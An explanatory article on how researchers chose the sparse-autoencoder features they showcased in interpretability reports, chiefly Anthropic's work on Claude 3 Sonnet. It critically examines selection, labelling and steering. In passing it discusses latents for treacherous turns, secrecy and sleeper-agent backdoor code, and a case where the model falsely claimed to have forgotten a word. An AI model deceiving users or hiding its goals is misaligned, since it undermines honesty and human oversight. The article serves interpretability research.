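# How Showcased Features Were Chosen in Landmark Sparse Autoencoder Reports

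## Sparse autoencoders and the three choices behind a showcased feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few units, drawn from a set that can contain millions. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because a model's raw internal activity is a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. They hope that each unit stands for something a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's output by breaking its computation into parts.

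Most people who have heard of SAEs know them through a handful of examples. The best known come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, another that responds to errors in computer code, and several that respond to secrecy, manipulation and betrayal. Anthropic put the report on its research site in May 2024, and a preprint followed in May 2026. The report calls every unit a "feature", but many later researchers prefer "latent", which doesn't presuppose that the unit means anything. All the latents one SAE has learned make up its dictionary, and a showcased feature is a latent that researchers picked out, named and displayed in a report. How much showcased features can tell a reader about the rest of the dictionary depends on how the researchers chose them.

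### Activations, and the trouble with single neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the list; each adds its output to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the running total, which researchers call the residual stream, as

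$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the total after layer $i$, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is what attention adds there and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ is what the MLP adds. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations at that point. A neuron is one position in the list inside an MLP, and it "fires" when its number is high.

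It is hard to understand a model by looking at the text that makes each neuron fire, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. An older image model, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

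Most SAE work rests on an explanation from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. If each concept appears in only a small share of texts, few concepts are active at once, so a network can give each one its own direction with only a little interference. Concepts then outnumber neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Elhage and colleagues produced this arrangement, which they call superposition, in very small artificial networks. They suspected that it also exists in real networks, and cited as evidence that real networks have the kind of polysemantic neurons their toy networks predict.

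A neuron can come to have several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because its loss is lower.

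A neuron can also seem specific to one concept only because of which texts researchers tested it on. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that fire on a compound term such as "social security" but not on other word pairs that share one of its words. They found many that distinguished these cases almost perfectly, but when they ran a much wider range of text through the model, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

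Work from 2026 has weakened the case against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* includes a test of subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly with every other neuron held at its average value, which is about as compact as the best result with SAE latents. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that much of the overlap researchers had attributed to superposition comes from shared word forms. For example, a neuron fires for both senses of "bank" because it tracks the word. These results make the claim that neurons are useless as units too strong, though neither shows that a typical neuron has one meaning across all text.

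### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

Researchers use SAEs to find directions in a model's activations instead of studying individual neurons. In its public announcement of the 2024 work, Anthropic said that neurons combine into features and features into internal states, just as letters combine into words and words into sentences. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer model into 4,096 latents for their main analysis. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

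The first half of the network, the encoder, decides how strongly each latent fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation for one token, a list of $D$ numbers that the researchers first rescale so that its average squared length is $D$. The row $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i,\cdot}$ holds the learned encoder weights of latent $i$, and $b^{enc}_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is zero for nearly every latent on nearly every token.

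The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from whatever fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

$F$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, $f_i$ is short for $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$ (column $i$ of the decoder's weight matrix, which the report writes $\mathbf{W}^{dec}$), $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed starting point and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make this loss as small as possible:

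$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\big(f_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + f_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + f_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training activations, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the activation. The second term adds a penalty for each latent in proportion to how strongly it fires, and $\lambda$, which was 5 in the 2024 report, sets the size of the penalty. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of the latent's direction, the SAE could halve every $f_i$ and double every direction, which would rebuild exactly the same activation with half the penalty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of working notes from the month before that report, Conerly and colleagues judged this factor the most important change to their training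 since 2023.

A simple case shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose that only one latent matters, that its direction has length 1, and that the activation lies along it with true strength $a$. The SAE then minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best choice is $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 5$, a true strength of 10 becomes 7.5, and a true strength of 2 becomes 0. So the penalty produces sparsity by setting weak latents to zero, but it also understates the strong ones. This defect is known as shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues list it among their limitations.

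Later designs address this problem directly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents for each input, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a firing threshold. Soon after the May report, Anthropic's team confirmed in a note on its Transformer Circuits Thread that TopK and another newer type, the gated SAE, clearly outperformed the penalty above. The best-known showcased features therefore come from a design that its own makers soon found to perform worse than newer ones.

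The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents and has no term for meaning. Templeton and colleagues call it only a proxy for the interpretability they wanted. People or other models name the latents after training.

### The size of the 2024 dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, so a latent for something very rare could be included. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, and for the largest dictionary it matches the figure Templeton and colleagues report.

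| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A label such as 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, gives the dictionary and then the latent's number in it. In each of the three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on the average token. In the largest, that is less than one in 40,000 of the latents still alive. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the latents did not capture up to 35% of it.

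The body of the report lists about fifty latents by number, and an appendix lists ninety that may be relevant to safety, eight of them repeats. Together these are fewer than one in 100,000 of the live latents.

### Example texts, labels and clamping

Researchers usually find out what a latent responds to by collecting its top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues ran two public collections of text, The Pile and Common Crawl, through Claude 3 Sonnet and ranked the passages for each latent. The highest-ranked passages for latent 1M/3 include ones about train lines that all have to cross one bridge and about the rail tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco. They named the latent "Transit infrastructure".

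Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers have a language model look at the examples and write a short description, called an automatic label. Claude wrote most of the descriptions in the 2024 appendix, where one entry is "Villainous plots to take over the world". Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a lay summary of the 2023 work, describes a way to grade a label. A model is given only the description and predicts how the latent will fire, and the predictions are scored for accuracy.

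Examples and labels concern what switches a latent on. To see what it does to the model's output, researchers clamp it, which means that they force it to a chosen value $c$ while the model runs. This is also known as steering. Templeton and colleagues leave the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild untouched, so the edit amounts to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

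at every token. They state $c$ as a multiple of the highest value that they had recorded for the latent. With the transit latent at five times its maximum, the model brought up a bridge in an answer that otherwise had none.

### Three choices between a dictionary and its reader

After a sparse autoencoder is trained, somebody chooses which latent to show readers, which of the texts that activate it to print, and which name or demonstration to attach.

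Of the three choices, the choice of latent leaves out the most. Templeton and colleagues selected their four opening examples for having straightforward interpretations, and write that these are "not intended to be a representative example of all features in our SAEs". A few good cases are enough to show that interpretable latents exist, which was their aim at that point, but a claim about the typical latent needs a representative sample. Dictionary size also matters, because a single "San Francisco" latent in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M, and authors can show whichever version reads best.

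For each showcased feature, the report prints about five snippets that its authors considered representative of the 20 passages that activate it most strongly. The accompanying feature browser, a web interface for looking up latents, links to a larger random sample. A latent in a large dictionary may fire on thousands of passages, most of them far more weakly than on the top 20. Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons illustrate the risk of judging any unit from a narrow set of texts.

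Naming the latent is another choice. The body of the report calls latent 34M/29589962 "Treacherous turns", a phrase from writing on AI risk for a system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. Its examples concern a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete, prosecutors who needn't keep their word after a confession, and online platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. The appendix calls the same latent "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Both names fit the examples, but only the first suggests dangerous AI. A name can be tested by its specificity, which is how often the named concept is present when the latent fires, and its sensitivity, which is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. The 2024 report measured specificity for a few latents and described difficulty measuring sensitivity at all.

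Demonstrations also involve choosing a steering strength. Templeton and colleagues usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum they had seen in ordinary text. They found that the strength needed for an interesting result varied by latent and was typically outside the range seen in ordinary text, while extreme settings, such as 100 times the maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense.

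Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for claims about SAE latents, and they rank a label lowest if it rests only on selected activating examples. A description ranks higher if it predicts whether the latent fires on unseen text, including text where the latent should not fire. It ranks higher still if it also holds up against deliberate counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. The following sections test each of the three choices, starting with how Anthropic's researchers found the bridge, code error and deception features.

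## How Anthropic found the Golden Gate Bridge, code error and deception features

The largest of Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents, far too many for anyone to read through. Templeton and colleagues describe four fairly simple ways of searching them. They looked at which latents fired on a single prompt about a topic, compared the latents that fired on several prompts, looked near latents they already knew, and ranked latents by their estimated effect on the model's next word. Each method produces a list short enough to read, and each favours a different sort of latent.

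All four methods worked much better with automatic labels. A search returns a list of numbers such as 34M/17589304, and without labels a researcher would have to open each latent and read its example texts. Labels let the team skim the list, and Templeton and colleagues compare them to helpful variable names in a computer program. They don't discuss a probable drawback, which is that someone skimming labels will tend to stop at the striking ones and pass over a latent whose label is vague or wrong.

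### One prompt about the bridge

The team searched mainly with targeted prompts, usually a handful and sometimes just one. With a single prompt, a researcher writes a phrase about the concept, runs it through the model and sorts the latents by how strongly they fire on one token. This is typically the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole phrase. Only a small share of the latents fire on any one token, so even one prompt rules out nearly all of them before anyone reads a label.

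Templeton and colleagues illustrate the method with the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". These five latents in the 34M dictionary fire most strongly on the word "Bridge":

| Rank | Latent | What it fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | 34M/17589304 | The word "bridge" in several languages |
| 3 | 34M/26596740 | Words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate" |
| 4 | 34M/21213725 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, across languages |
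| 5 | 34M/27724527 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square |

All five latents are interpretable, but only the top one became famous. Of the others, two respond to the word "bridge", one to the phrase "Golden Gate", and one to landmarks in general. The method favours latents that activate strongly on a word the researcher thought to type, so it suits concrete things with well-known names and is much less likely to find latents for things nobody thought to ask about.

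This prompt returns the bridge feature, but Templeton and colleagues had already presented the feature when they described the search, and they don't say how they first found it. Their contribution statement credits Craig Citro with identifying the code error feature, Adam Jermyn with a family of features for famous people and Chris Olah with a family for geography. It credits nobody with the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a post from the same week, presents the bridge as one of millions of concepts that the team found in the model. Neither source shows whether somebody looked for the bridge deliberately or found it by chance while browsing. The difference matters a little, because only a chance find would suggest that latents this clear are common.

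The bridge is also one of the report's four opening examples. Templeton and colleagues wanted simple concepts for these examples because another model, Claude 3 Opus, would score how well each description fitted the text, and they expected its scores to be more reliable for simple concepts. Three of the four features respond to bridges, namely the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the transit infrastructure feature, and a tourist attractions feature whose examples include the Golden Gate Bridge. The fourth responds to brain sciences. Four features drawn at random from a dictionary this large would hardly ever have so much in common, and the researchers themselves warn that the four are not representative. Anthropic's public announcement omits that warning and presents the bridge feature alongside features for code bugs, gender bias in professions and keeping secrets.

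Templeton and colleagues checked that the bridge feature isn't tied to the English name. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in other languages, removed any English in brackets, and ran it through the model. In all the examples they print, which are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge and not to a particular spelling. But each sentence names the bridge, so the check can't show whether the feature would also fire on a passage that only describes it.

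The team ran a more systematic version of the same search to see which concepts have a latent. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each fires on. A person then judged whether a description was specific to the concept. Even in the 34M dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model can list every borough when asked.

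Whether a concept has a latent depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had a 50% chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the 34M dictionary, that frequency was a little less than one mention in every 12 million tokens. A search for a famous landmark was therefore more likely to succeed than a search for an obscure one.

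### Several prompts, and a picture of Taylor Swift

A single prompt also brings up a good deal that has nothing to do with the topic. The latents that fire most strongly are often ones for punctuation, syntax or a particular word. To get rid of them, the team used sets of prompts. They kept a latent only if it fired on every "positive" prompt, meaning every prompt about the concept, and they often added "negative" prompts on which it had to stay silent:

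$$f_i > 0 \text{ on every positive prompt}, \qquad f_i = 0 \text{ on every negative prompt}$$

For example, a researcher who wants a latent for flattery might write three compliments that share no important words, and add a plain factual sentence as the negative. This rules out latents for the word "wonderful", which don't fire on all three compliments, and latents for full stops, which also fire on the factual sentence. Templeton and colleagues sometimes had Claude 3 models write the positive prompts, for instance by asking for examples of "AIs pretending to be good".

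Negative prompts mattered most with images. The SAEs were trained only on text, but Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and some latents fired strongly on many images regardless of what they showed. The team ran a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge through the model and removed every latent that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining latent was the bridge feature. The second fires on descriptions of places and things in San Francisco, the third on the city's phone numbers, and the fourth on descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

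This method favours latents that fire across different wordings, so it finds general concepts better than a single prompt does. It also gives the researcher more influence over the result, because the choice of positive and negative prompts defines the concept. The method excludes a relevant latent if it misses one positive prompt or fires on the negative one.

Finding the showcased features seems to have taken very little prompting. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues compare steering methods on seven features that they could find quickly with one or two positive and negative texts. The seven include the code error, secrecy, sycophancy and gender bias features, and one for self-improving AI. They write that in most cases they had originally found the feature using those same texts.

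Templeton and colleagues count the ease of finding latents as an advantage of SAEs. Once the dictionary is trained, finding a latent for a new purpose takes one or a few good prompts, while a conventional probe, a detector built for one concept, can require a purpose-built dataset. But quick searches are also easy to forget when they fail. Apart from the boroughs and the four categories of concepts, they don't report how many of their searches failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate for the searches behind the showcased features.

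### Looking near a latent already found

Each latent has a direction in the model's activation space, and the team could look for other latents whose directions are close to it. They measured closeness by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two latents' directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Because all three dictionaries rebuild activations from the same layer, the comparison also works across dictionaries. The comparison needs no prompt, so it can find latents that a researcher would not have thought to look for.

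Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the bridge feature. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist regions abroad, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye, were further still. Anthropic's announcement also lists the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco, as neighbours. The team also found a group of earthquake latents in the 4M and 34M dictionaries that had no counterpart in that neighbourhood of the 1M dictionary.

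A latent's neighbours can also show how broad its subject is. Around a latent for immunology, the team found clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines, with one for legal and social immunity farther away. Around a latent for inner conflict, they found latents for balancing trade-offs, opposing principles, emotional struggle, relationship breakups and the phrase "catch-22".

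A search that starts from a showcased feature favours features related to what the researchers already find interesting, so it will mostly yield more features that are good to show. Templeton and colleagues write that the method consistently finds features with related meanings, and the neighbourhoods they describe support that. However, they judged relatedness by eye and don't report how often two close features are unrelated.

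### Ranking latents by their effect on the next word

A latent can fire strongly and make little difference to what the model writes next. To find the ones that do make a difference, the team used attribution, which estimates how much each latent pushes the model towards one next word over another. Before it picks a word, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Take two candidates, $A$ and $B$, with logits $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$. The attribution of latent $i$ at a given token is

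$$a_i = f_i \,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_A - \ell_B)$ gives how fast the gap between the two scores would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. If a latent fires at strength 10 and each unit widens the gap by 0.01, its attribution is 0.1. A latent that fires at strength 1 but widens the gap by 0.5 per unit has an attribution of 0.5, so it ranks higher.

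Attribution is an estimate, because it assumes that the effect grows linearly. Ablation tests the effect more directly by setting the latent to zero at one token and running the model again. That takes a separate run for every active latent at every token, so the team often used attribution as a first filter. On two example prompts where they did both for every active latent, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the ablation effect, while how strongly a latent fired had a correlation of only 0.12. Sorting by strength, as the single-prompt search does, was therefore a poor guide to which latents mattered for the model's answer on those prompts.

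In one of the two prompts, a man called John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete a sentence about how he feels. The two latents with the most effect on the choice between "sad" and "happy" were one for the wish to be alone and one for sadness. When the team ranked latents by average activation instead, several at the top fired on the marker that opens every text. After those came the latent for the wish to be alone, one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone".

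The other prompt asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Templeton and colleagues compared the right answer, Sacramento, with Albany. The five latents with the largest effects respond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. These look very much like the steps a person would take to answer the question. The latents would have been hard to find by activation alone, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active across the prompt and the California latent the 97th.

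As a check, the team changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents still ranked highest, now followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors, while the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. This makes it less likely that attribution had simply returned every latent connected with Bryant.

Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant case "somewhat cherry-picked". When they replaced Albany with a different wrong answer, the ranking sometimes brought up latents loosely connected with trivia questions or places. For some other prompts, most of the latents it found related to the input words or the output word, with no interesting steps in between. Templeton and colleagues suspect that in those cases most of the computation happens in layers before or after the middle one they studied. The Bryant prompt shows that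 a readable chain of steps can exist in that layer, but it gives very little evidence of how often one does.

Attribution favours latents that matter for one choice between two words, both picked by the researcher. It can find weakly firing latents, which the other prompt-based methods tend to miss. The team also used it to study refusals. After a user asked how to make methamphetamine and the reply had reached "I", the latent that pushed the model most strongly towards "cannot" was one that fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

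### Errors and vulnerabilities in code

For a concept more abstract than a landmark, the team turned to programming. Code allows exact statements that are hard to make about ordinary prose, such as whether a program is correct or what type a variable has. They began with a short Python function meant to add two numbers, "left" and "right". Its last line misspells "right" as "rihgt", so Python would stop with an error. Latent 1M/1013764 fired almost continuously from the typo onward.

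Several explanations would fit that result, and the team tried further texts to separate them:

| Text | Did the latent fire? | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same typo in the languages C and Scheme | Yes | It responds only to Python |
| "rihgt" in walking directions in English | No | It responds to any typo |
| A division by zero in Python | Yes | It responds only to typos in code |
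| A function that prints a message a given number of times, called with −1 | Yes | It responds only to typos in code |

This is stronger evidence than a list of top-activating examples, because each test could have failed. The researchers also read through the passages that activated the latent and found more cases: array overflows, text added to a number, writing to a null pointer (an address where nothing can be stored), a claim that 1 equals 2, and programs that exit with an error code. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code.

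"Code error" is still a slightly imprecise name, because the latent seems to activate on code that looks wrong or signals failure, a wider category than code that will break. Calling the printing function with −1 doesn't cause an error in Python, which prints nothing. One of the published top examples contains a loop set to run until 0 equals 1, which is an ordinary way to write a loop that never ends. A program that exits with an error code may be doing what its author wanted.

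The top examples alone would have been weak evidence. Several come from code apparently written to fail on purpose, with names such as "thisFunctionCrashes", "hahahaICrash" and "notAValidPythonModule", so they can't show whether the latent responds to errors or to talk about crashing. The tests that misspell "right" as "rihgt" can separate the two, because nothing in those functions mentions a failure.

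Templeton and colleagues add that they have not shown that the code error feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many features exist for different kinds. They give no figure for how often it fires on working code or misses a bug. They guess that more abstract features are more likely to span many programming languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found. The simpler syntax features, which they had chosen mainly because they fired on Python examples, also fired to some extent on Java, a related language, but not on a distant one such as Haskell.

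Searching in code also turned up latents that follow what a function does. Latent 1M/697189 fires on a function's name if the function adds numbers, but not if it multiplies them. It fires even if the function adds only by calling another function that adds. Like the code error feature, it was hand-picked, and it is mainly useful as evidence that a latent can respond to something other than surface wording.

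The team found a related feature, for unsafe code, by a different route. Here they used a small set of secure and vulnerable code examples, adapted from earlier research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave deceptively. They then fitted a linear classifier, a simple formula that sorts examples into two groups, using the activity of the latents as its input:

$$s = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_F f_F$$

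Training adjusts the weights $w_0$ to $w_F$ so that $s$ tends to be high for vulnerable code and low for secure code. The firing of a latent with a large weight helps tell the two apart. The search found latent 1M/570621.

A classifier can find a latent that separates two groups of texts even if that latent is never the most active one on any single text. It can also pick up an accidental difference between the groups, for instance if the vulnerable examples happen to be shorter. Templeton and colleagues don't give the size of the dataset or list the other latents that the classifier picked out. They report that the unsafe code feature fires on abstract discussions of security weaknesses as well as on vulnerable code, which makes an accidental difference a less likely explanation. It also fires on pictures of people getting past security measures. Another feature, for backdoors (hidden ways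 into a program), fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The team chose these pictures by hand, so they show that the features can fire on such images but not what else activates them.

### Secrecy, treacherous turns and biding time

The features that drew the most attention from people worried about AI are the five under the heading of deception, power-seeking and manipulation: self-improving AI, influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time and hiding strength, and secrecy. Templeton and colleagues credit eight people with finding the safety-relevant features as a whole, but mostly don't say which search each feature came from. The secrecy and self-improving AI features are partial exceptions, since both are on the list of seven features that could be found using one or two short texts.

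The example texts for the deception features are mostly about people, although the features' names suggest a scheming machine. For the secrecy feature, Templeton and colleagues print passages about black-ops missions, a donation under a false name, and secret court orders that force companies to act. For biding time, the passages include a man who stays quiet for nearly ten years and an army too weak to fight back. Of the five features, only the one for self-improving AI has printed examples about AI.

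The longer list in the appendix is even looser. It has ten latents under "Deception and social manipulation", and some fit the heading well, such as one for people fooling or tricking others. Others fit less well, such as one for text that expresses an opinion or takes a stance, and one for expressions of empathy, which the body of the report discusses under sycophancy. The researchers listed latents they thought might be relevant to safety, so a latent's place under this heading doesn't mean that it represents deception.

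Templeton and colleagues write that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. The model's training text contains countless stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so one would expect it to have features for them. They also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. They are more interested in when these features fire, such as whether they do so while the model talks about its own goals. They say their work shows that many features are plausibly useful for safety, but not that any of them is. Anthropic similarly tells general readers that the presence of a sycophancy feature means only that Claude could be sycophantic.

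### The internal conflict feature

In one case in the report, the model was untruthful. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do because the word stays in the conversation and the model processes the whole conversation each time it writes. By default, it claimed to have forgotten the word.

The team then looked at which latents were active just before the model's final response and found 1M/284095, which they call "Internal conflicts and dilemmas". Its top examples include a man in "a terrible quandary", someone who is "so torn", and a programmer undecided about a court case involving Apple. When the researchers clamped it to twice its maximum, the model repeated the word and wrote that it could not forget.

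Nobody was looking for the internal conflict latent. Templeton and colleagues use it to argue for SAEs over methods that need a target in advance, since they might not have predicted that such a latent would be active there. The argument is fair, because a detector trained to find lying would have found only lying, if anything.

The discovery also depended a great deal on what caught the researchers' attention. Other latents were active at the same point, but the report names only this one. It doesn't compare this case with ones where the model answers truthfully, so a reader can't tell whether the latent fires especially when the model says something false. The latent's neighbours include balancing trade-offs and opposing principles, so it may instead have been responding to a clash between an instruction and what the model can do. The clamping result is evidence that the latent's direction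 can affect the answer, but why the latent was active in the first place remains an open question. A later section evaluates evidence from clamping.

### Questions to the model about itself

The report's most eye-catching list comes from a search with positive and negative prompts. The team asked the model four questions: what it is like to be the model, what is going on in its head, how it is doing and how it feels. They collected the latents that fired most strongly and removed those that also fired when someone asked about today's weather. This step was meant to filter out latents for the chat format itself, some of which fire on almost any exchange between a user and an assistant.

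Templeton and colleagues list the twelve remaining latents in a table. One is for ghosts, souls and angels, and others are for androids and similar artificial beings, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, being trapped or confined, and characters who realise that they are fictional. They conclude that the model's representation of its own assistant character draws on common ideas about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised.

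The full list also includes more ordinary latents than that summary suggests. They represent quotation marks and reported speech, words such as "never" and "not", first-person pronouns, employees in service jobs, and people who reply "I'm fine" without meaning it. One would expect the last of these after "How are you doing?", whoever is being asked.

The weather question is also a weak filter because, unlike the four questions, it is neither about the model nor about anyone's inner life. A question about how a friend is feeling would have helped to separate these two differences. The labels are a further complication, because neither the SAEs' training data nor the text collections that supplied the example passages included conversations in the format that Claude uses. The team therefore used descriptions based on film dialogue, web comments and similar text to interpret latents that fired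 in a chat with an assistant.

Templeton and colleagues also caution that a latent for dangerous AI doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals, and that latents for consciousness don't imply that it is conscious. They suggest some harmless explanations. For example, the model may use latents for emotions when it tells a person that it has no emotions, and latents for harmful AI when it explains that it was trained to be harmless.

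## How other reports chose the features they showed

Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for topics they already had in mind, such as a landmark or a programming error. In other well-known reports, some researchers picked latents because a simple program could check what they respond to, while others picked latents that fired more after a model had learned bad behaviour, or chose them by their labels. To compare these reports, readers need to know how many latents the researchers could choose from, how they narrowed them down, how many they showed, and whether they also showed any they hadn't hand-picked.

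### Latents that a program can check

In Anthropic's 2023 report on a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They set aside 168 that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, leaving 3,636. They examined four of these in detail, one each for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of writing computer data with 64 ordinary characters.

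Bricken and colleagues describe the four as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They wanted to show, among other things, that each latent has high specificity and high sensitivity for its own kind of text. Checking this over millions of tokens takes an automatic judge of what kind of text each token belongs to. Such a judge is easy to build when the characters alone give the answer. Arabic and Hebrew letters have their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and DNA sequences use only the letters A, T, C and G. The researchers scored each string of text $s$ like this:

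$$\text{score}(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

$P(s \mid \text{context})$ is the probability of the string in a given context, such as DNA text, and $P(s)$ is its probability in the training data. The researchers treat DNA as a random string of its four letters, so any given six-letter string has a probability of $(1/4)^6$, or about one in 4,000. "GATTCC" is much rarer than that in ordinary text, so its score is well above zero. Short strings can mislead because one like "CAT" may be part of a gene or an ordinary word, so the researchers always scored at least two tokens together.

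They then measured the correlation between each latent's activity and the score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Feature | Correlation with the score | Researchers' explanation for the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The score misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-" |
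| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another latent may cover part of the characters that the model splits into several tokens |
| base64 | 0.38 | The score is too broad and also picks out hexadecimal numbers, which have their own latent |

For DNA and base64, the researchers attribute the disagreements mostly to errors in the score, not the latent. Their evidence is strongest for DNA, where the latent correctly indicated DNA in all but two of the disagreements in a grid of random examples. The Arabic result is impressive because Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires but only 0.13% of the training tokens, a difference of about 600 times.

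This kind of test also works only for latents whose subject can be scored. Bricken and colleagues could not easily write a score for text about fantasy games, for example, and the same would be true of irony or legal argument. Their best-tested latents all respond to text that a short program can recognise from its characters, so they give little evidence of how well an SAE separates meanings.

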